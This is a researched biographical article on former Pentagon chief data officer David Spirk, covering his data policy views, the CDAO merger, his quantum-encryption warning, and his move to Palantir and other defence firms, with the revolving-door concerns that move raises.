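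In FedScoop's *David Spirk, DOD chief data officer, to depart*, Spirk argued against a single data standard or common data model for the whole department, because commercial companies don't work that way and it would make the department less flexible. He thought each system could keep its own format as long as it had an open interface. But two connected systems can still define "ready" differently. To address this problem, his own strategy called for a department-wide data dictionary with a "controlled, yet flexible" vocabulary. The two positions are consistent if he objected only to one rigid model for everything and accepted some shared definitions, but somebody still has to write those definitions and get the services to agree on them.

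Spirk disagreed with a common argument, which reporters put to him, that China would win any contest over data because it has more people and can force companies to hand over what they collect. He accepted that China could gather data on its citizens in ways the United States should not copy, but he didn't see that as an overall advantage. He thought what mattered was how quickly and accurately each side could turn data into decisions. He believed the United States would fall behind only if the government stopped working closely with universities and technology companies, and he called the leading cloud providers "national security treasures".

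Spirk was probably right about the citizens' data, because shopping records and street cameras are of little help in training a model to find a missile launcher from the air. That takes military footage and people who can label it. His confidence about the wider contest is harder to assess, because a serving official was unlikely to tell reporters that his own department was losing. Nicolas Chaillan, who had resigned as the Air Force's chief software officer a few months earlier, was saying that it was. *China wins data wars unless American businesses, universities team with U.S. gov't* (Lovelace, 2022) presents both men's views. Chaillan blamed technology companies' reluctance to work with the government, so he and Spirk agreed that this cooperation mattered most, though they differed on how badly the contest was going.

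### The merger and the CDO post since

The first task in Hicks's 2021 memo was to assess whether the CDO should become independent of the CIO and whether the Pentagon should combine its scattered data offices. Spirk's office wrote the assessment, and Hicks had outside firms review it. A few months later she phoned Spirk and the heads of JAIC and the Defense Digital Service, a small team of software specialists, to say she was merging their organisations. The resulting Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) began work on 1 February 2022 and also absorbed Advana.

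Spirk supported the merger even though it put a new chief between him and the deputy secretary. When a reporter asked whether it would create red tape or take away his authority, he said it would knock down "bureaucratic walls" by giving all the offices one leader. He could hardly have criticized his boss's decision on the record, but he also gave a specific reason for supporting it. He said the new chief would rank with the department's other top officials and so give data a lead role.

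The barriers lasted longer than Spirk expected. Hicks wanted a charter setting out the new office's powers by June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later, according to a 2024 evaluation by the Department of Defense Inspector General. Both CDAO and CIO officials told the evaluators that the lack of policy had caused confusion about who was responsible for what. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under its research undersecretary, ending the direct reporting line to the deputy secretary that Hicks had set up.

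The CDO's job still exists inside the CDAO. On 6 March 2026 the Pentagon gave it to Gavin Kliger, a computer scientist who had worked on Elon Musk's effort to overhaul the government, according to the Reuters report *Pentagon taps former DOGE official to lead its AI efforts* (Alper and Satter, 2026). Kliger's version of the job includes overseeing the department's main AI projects and working directly with the companies that build the most advanced models. It also includes enforcing Hicks's data decrees, according to his official biography, the Department of War's *Gavin Kliger*.

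## Why did he leave, and what has he done since?

Spirk left the Defense Department on a Friday in March 2022, the day after he discussed his departure with FedScoop. He didn't say what he would do next or who would replace him. Inside Defense reported the following week that he had resigned "without a clear successor". The department named Margaret Palmieri, who had set up the Navy's digital warfare office, as principal deputy in the new CDAO, a different job from his.

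Spirk said he was leaving because he had made a two-year commitment and wanted to rejoin his family in Florida, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon's Outgoing Data Boss Warns of Quantum Cyber Threats*. This is believable, since he had worked in Tampa before he went to the Pentagon. He had served about 21 months, though, and he left within weeks of the merger that put a new chief above him. The merger may have affected his timing, but he praised the new office as he left, and no source reports a quarrel.

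### The quantum warning

In April 2022, in his first interview since leaving, Spirk told Bloomberg that the Pentagon urgently needed to invest in defences against quantum computers. Much of the encryption that protects data in transit relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, such as finding the two primes that were multiplied to make a very large number. A quantum computer works with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, and could solve a few problems, including this one, in far fewer steps. Someone with a large and reliable enough machine could work out the secret keys and read the messages.

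Spirk thought military uses of quantum computing could be only five to ten years away. He added that a quantum computer would expose the encrypted data that adversaries had already gathered. A spy agency can copy messages it can't read and store them until it can. In his view, too few senior leaders were "getting their heads around the implications of quantum".

Most experts were less alarmed than Spirk about the date. Bloomberg reported that they generally expected large-scale quantum computing to take 15 to 20 years, if it was ever built. Joe Altepeter, who ran a new Pentagon research project on whether a breakthrough could come sooner, said that several "hardware miracles" were still needed. Spirk and the other experts may have been estimating different things, because a smaller machine could have some military use without being able to break codes. Spirk's estimate was still on the early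 side, and the interview includes no evidence for it.

His case for starting immediately holds up even if the experts were right. The National Security Agency had said that rolling out new encryption could take 20 years or more. Jonathan Katz, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Bloomberg that the department would have to upgrade parts of submarines, tanks and helicopters as well as its servers and laptops. If the change takes 20 years and the machine arrives in 15 to 20, the department would finish late or only just in time, even if it started in 2022. An adversary could also use the machine to read files stolen earlier. If a file copied in 2022 had to stay secret for 25 years, as a list of informants might, the machine would arrive too early under either forecast.

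A Pentagon spokesperson, Tim Gorman, replied that the department took the matter seriously and that "a significant effort" was under way. In a memo that January, the president had also told agencies to set a timeline for the change. Spirk's disagreement with the department was therefore about how quickly to make the change.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was then choosing new encryption methods from seven finalists. It published its first final standards in August 2024, and the government was still moving its systems to them in late 2026. It is too early to say who was right about the machines, since Spirk's range is 2027 to 2032 and the experts' is 2037 to 2042.

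### Palantir and the other companies

Spirk's first reported job after the Pentagon was as a special adviser to CalypsoAI, which tested and validated AI systems for other organisations. He was to help the company speed up AI adoption, according to Thropp in *Former DOD Chief Data Officer David Spirk Added to CalypsoAI Team*. The job was closely related to checking models, which he had talked about while in office.

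In June 2022 he joined the government advisory board of Fortem Technologies, which makes equipment for stopping hostile drones. ExecutiveBiz reports that he wanted to help get the equipment into operational use. He praised Fortem's understanding of how to use the data it collected to give operators and analysts an advantage.

Palantir hired Spirk as a senior counselor in July, about four months after he left the department. Palantir's software connects an organisation's separate databases so people can search and analyse them together, which is close to what Spirk had been trying to do across the military. He was hired to help the company's leaders expand its government and international business, according to FedScoop's *Ex-DOD chief data officer David Spirk joins Palantir*. Palantir was already building a system for Army intelligence data and competing for the Army's next targeting ground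 station. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Thropp's *Former DOD Chief Data Officer David Spirk Named Senior Counselor at Palantir*, Spirk presented the move as a continuation of his career in government data.

In February 2025 he joined the board of PDW, a company in Huntsville, Alabama, that makes small drones for military and government use. Its products include a quadcopter and attack drones that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. The chairman was Gen. Tony Thomas, who had hired Spirk at SOCOM seven years earlier. SOCOM is also one of PDW's customers. The company said Spirk would bring expertise in technology and data, but did not specify his duties.

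The announcement listed seven other positions besides Palantir:

- board member at Andromeda by Valkyrie, part of the AI company Valkyrie
- advisory board member at Fortem
- advisory board member at Shift5, which collects and analyses data from the computers on board aircraft, trains and military vehicles
- advisory board member at Colossal Biosciences, which is trying to recreate extinct animals such as the woolly mammoth
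- strategic adviser to US Innovative Technologies, an investment fund
- strategic adviser to Beowulf AI
- strategic adviser to Fulcrum Autonomy

CalypsoAI was no longer on the list by then. The 2026 biography from eMerge Americas no longer lists Shift5 but still lists the rest, along with Palantir and PDW. Neither biography says when he started most of these roles, what he does in them or whether he owns shares. There seem to be no reports of further changes as of early December 2026.

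### From customer to supplier

As chief data officer, Spirk publicly praised technology built by Palantir, his next main employer. In January 2022 he told the Defense Writers Group that Northern Command and the Army's 18th Airborne Corps were using data tools from Project Maven to understand the battlefield faster and make targeting decisions, Federal News Network reports. He also said the Army was doing "a tremendous job", and gave its use of Vantage, a Palantir product, as an example. The Army extended its use of Vantage in 2024 under a contract worth up to $618.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Extends Army Vantage Deal With $618.9 Million Contract* (2024).

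Palantir's part in Maven began in 2018, when Drew Cukor, who ran the project, asked several organisations to work on a platform that would show video, other data and the AI's detections in one place. Kraus writes that Palantir's prototype largely won and became the Maven Smart System. Palantir's work became public in December 2019, when The Next Web (2019) relayed a report that the company was building AI to analyse drone video. That report relied on one anonymous source, so the later histories give a better account of what Palantir supplied. The 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for targeting in 2020, so the Maven tools that Spirk praised there were almost certainly Palantir's.

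The Maven Smart System puts information from many sources on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models, which may come from elsewhere, mark possible targets in drone or satellite pictures. A user can pick one, compare the distance, time and fuel for the aircraft or weapons that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result. Staff previously had to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

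The largest known Maven contracts came after Spirk left office. In May 2024 the department signed a five-year, $480 million deal with Palantir, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *'Growing demand' sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025). In March 2026 the deputy secretary ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a senior official who said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, during the war with Iran.

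Moves like Spirk's raise two main worries. An official who hopes for a job with a supplier may favour it while still in office. After the move, the supplier has someone who knows the department's plans and can phone its decision-makers, an advantage its rivals may not have. Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) names Spirk among several people who moved between Palantir and the CDAO or jobs close to it. Another is Greg Little, the Advana director who had worked with Spirk and who became a senior counselor at Palantir in August 2023. The project's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, argues in *TTP Report* (2025) that the company uses these hires, along with lobbying and fears about China, to secure a permanent place in Washington. Critics make a similar case in Britain, where Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker (2026), in *The Palantir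 pipeline*, count more than 30 senior officials whom Palantir has hired.

US law mostly limits what former officials may do for a new employer and leaves them free to take the job. Under the main federal statute, section 207 of title 18:

- Former officials may never try to influence the government for someone else on a specific contract or case in which they took a substantial personal part.
- For two years, they may not do so on specific contracts or cases that fell under their responsibility in their last year.
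- For one year, senior officials may not contact their old department on behalf of anyone else to seek official action.

Under another law, people who held certain roles in awarding or managing a contract worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from that contractor for a year. Since late 2017, the most senior Pentagon officials have also faced a one- or two-year ban on lobbying the department or helping others prepare to lobby it.

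Spirk was probably senior enough for the one-year limit to apply. If so, he could advise Palantir from his first day there but could not approach the department on its behalf until March 2023. Advice inside a company is much harder for outsiders to check than a meeting at the Pentagon. Palantir still makes use of the distinction between advising and lobbying. In November 2026, as Democrats prepared to investigate its government contracts, it hired the former Democratic senator Jon Tester, who called the role "advisory in nature" and "not lobbying", according to *Palantir Hires Former Democratic Senator and Braces for Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026).

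Supporters of such moves point out that the government needs people who understand commercial technology, and that fewer would accept a Pentagon salary if the job barred them from their industry afterwards. Companies also build better military software when they employ people who know how commanders use it. These are good reasons to let officials move, but they are compatible with a wait of more than four months. After a longer wait, companies could still use an official's general experience, but the official's contacts and knowledge of current plans would be out of date.

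No source alleges that Spirk broke a rule or steered a contract to Palantir. The company was working on Maven two years before he took the Pentagon job. His main platform in office was Advana, which the department had launched with Booz Allen Hamilton. The memo he helped write made it harder for senior leaders' offices to choose anything else. When a reporter asked him about vendors in January 2022, he said he saw a place both for systems the government assembles from many companies' parts and for systems supplied entirely by one vendor, provided that the products had open interfaces. He said anyone who didn't meet that standard would have no place in government.

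This is fairly good evidence against simple favouritism, though it can't show what influenced him. Palantir had good reason to hire someone who already believed in the kind of product it sells, and his praise would look much the same whether or not he was thinking about a future job.

### What he has argued since

Spirk's public statements since 2022 are few and mostly short. One of his roles was AI commissioner for the Global Tech Security Commission, which the Atlantic Council and the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy launched in May 2022. The commission set out to write a strategy for democracies to develop and protect technology in competition with authoritarian states. It covered 17 areas of technology, and its commissioners came from companies and institutions in more than a dozen countries.

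His statement for the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy begins, "The U.S. cannot assume any advantage in the AI arms race." He wanted Washington to speed up innovation and build users' confidence in AI through "robust testing and validation offered by the private sector". He sounded more worried than in January 2022, when he played down China's advantage. The two positions are compatible, but his incentives had changed, because a company that sells AI to the military benefits when people worry about falling behind.

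The call for testing is sensible, but leaving it to private companies is more debatable. They may have better tools and staff than the government, but a company that depends on military contracts may be reluctant to fail a product its customer wants. Spirk also had a connection to CalypsoAI, which sold such testing.

He has also written an opinion article about drones for the national security site The Cipher Brief. He opens with the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, writing that drones, "once toys or tools, have morphed into weapons". The author biography in The Cipher Brief's *Dave Spirk* mentions Palantir and the commission but not Fortem, which sells defences against drones, or PDW, which sells drones. Both companies stand to gain if governments take the threat more seriously. In 2026 he was also a speaker at eMerge Americas, a technology conference, in a session on investing in autonomy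 and on computing close to the battlefield.

Spirk has said little in public about AI safety more broadly or about limits on autonomous weapons. His remarks on testing come closest, but they deal with whether a system works as intended. Even if a drone passed every accuracy test, people would still have to decide whether it should be allowed to choose its own targets. Requiring human approval doesn't fully resolve this either. One officer quoted by Kraus described agreeing with Maven's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

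The subject became a practical problem for Palantir in 2026, because its Maven Smart System used Anthropic's language model, Claude. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that restricted Claude's use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. Spirk does not appear to have taken a public position on the dispute.
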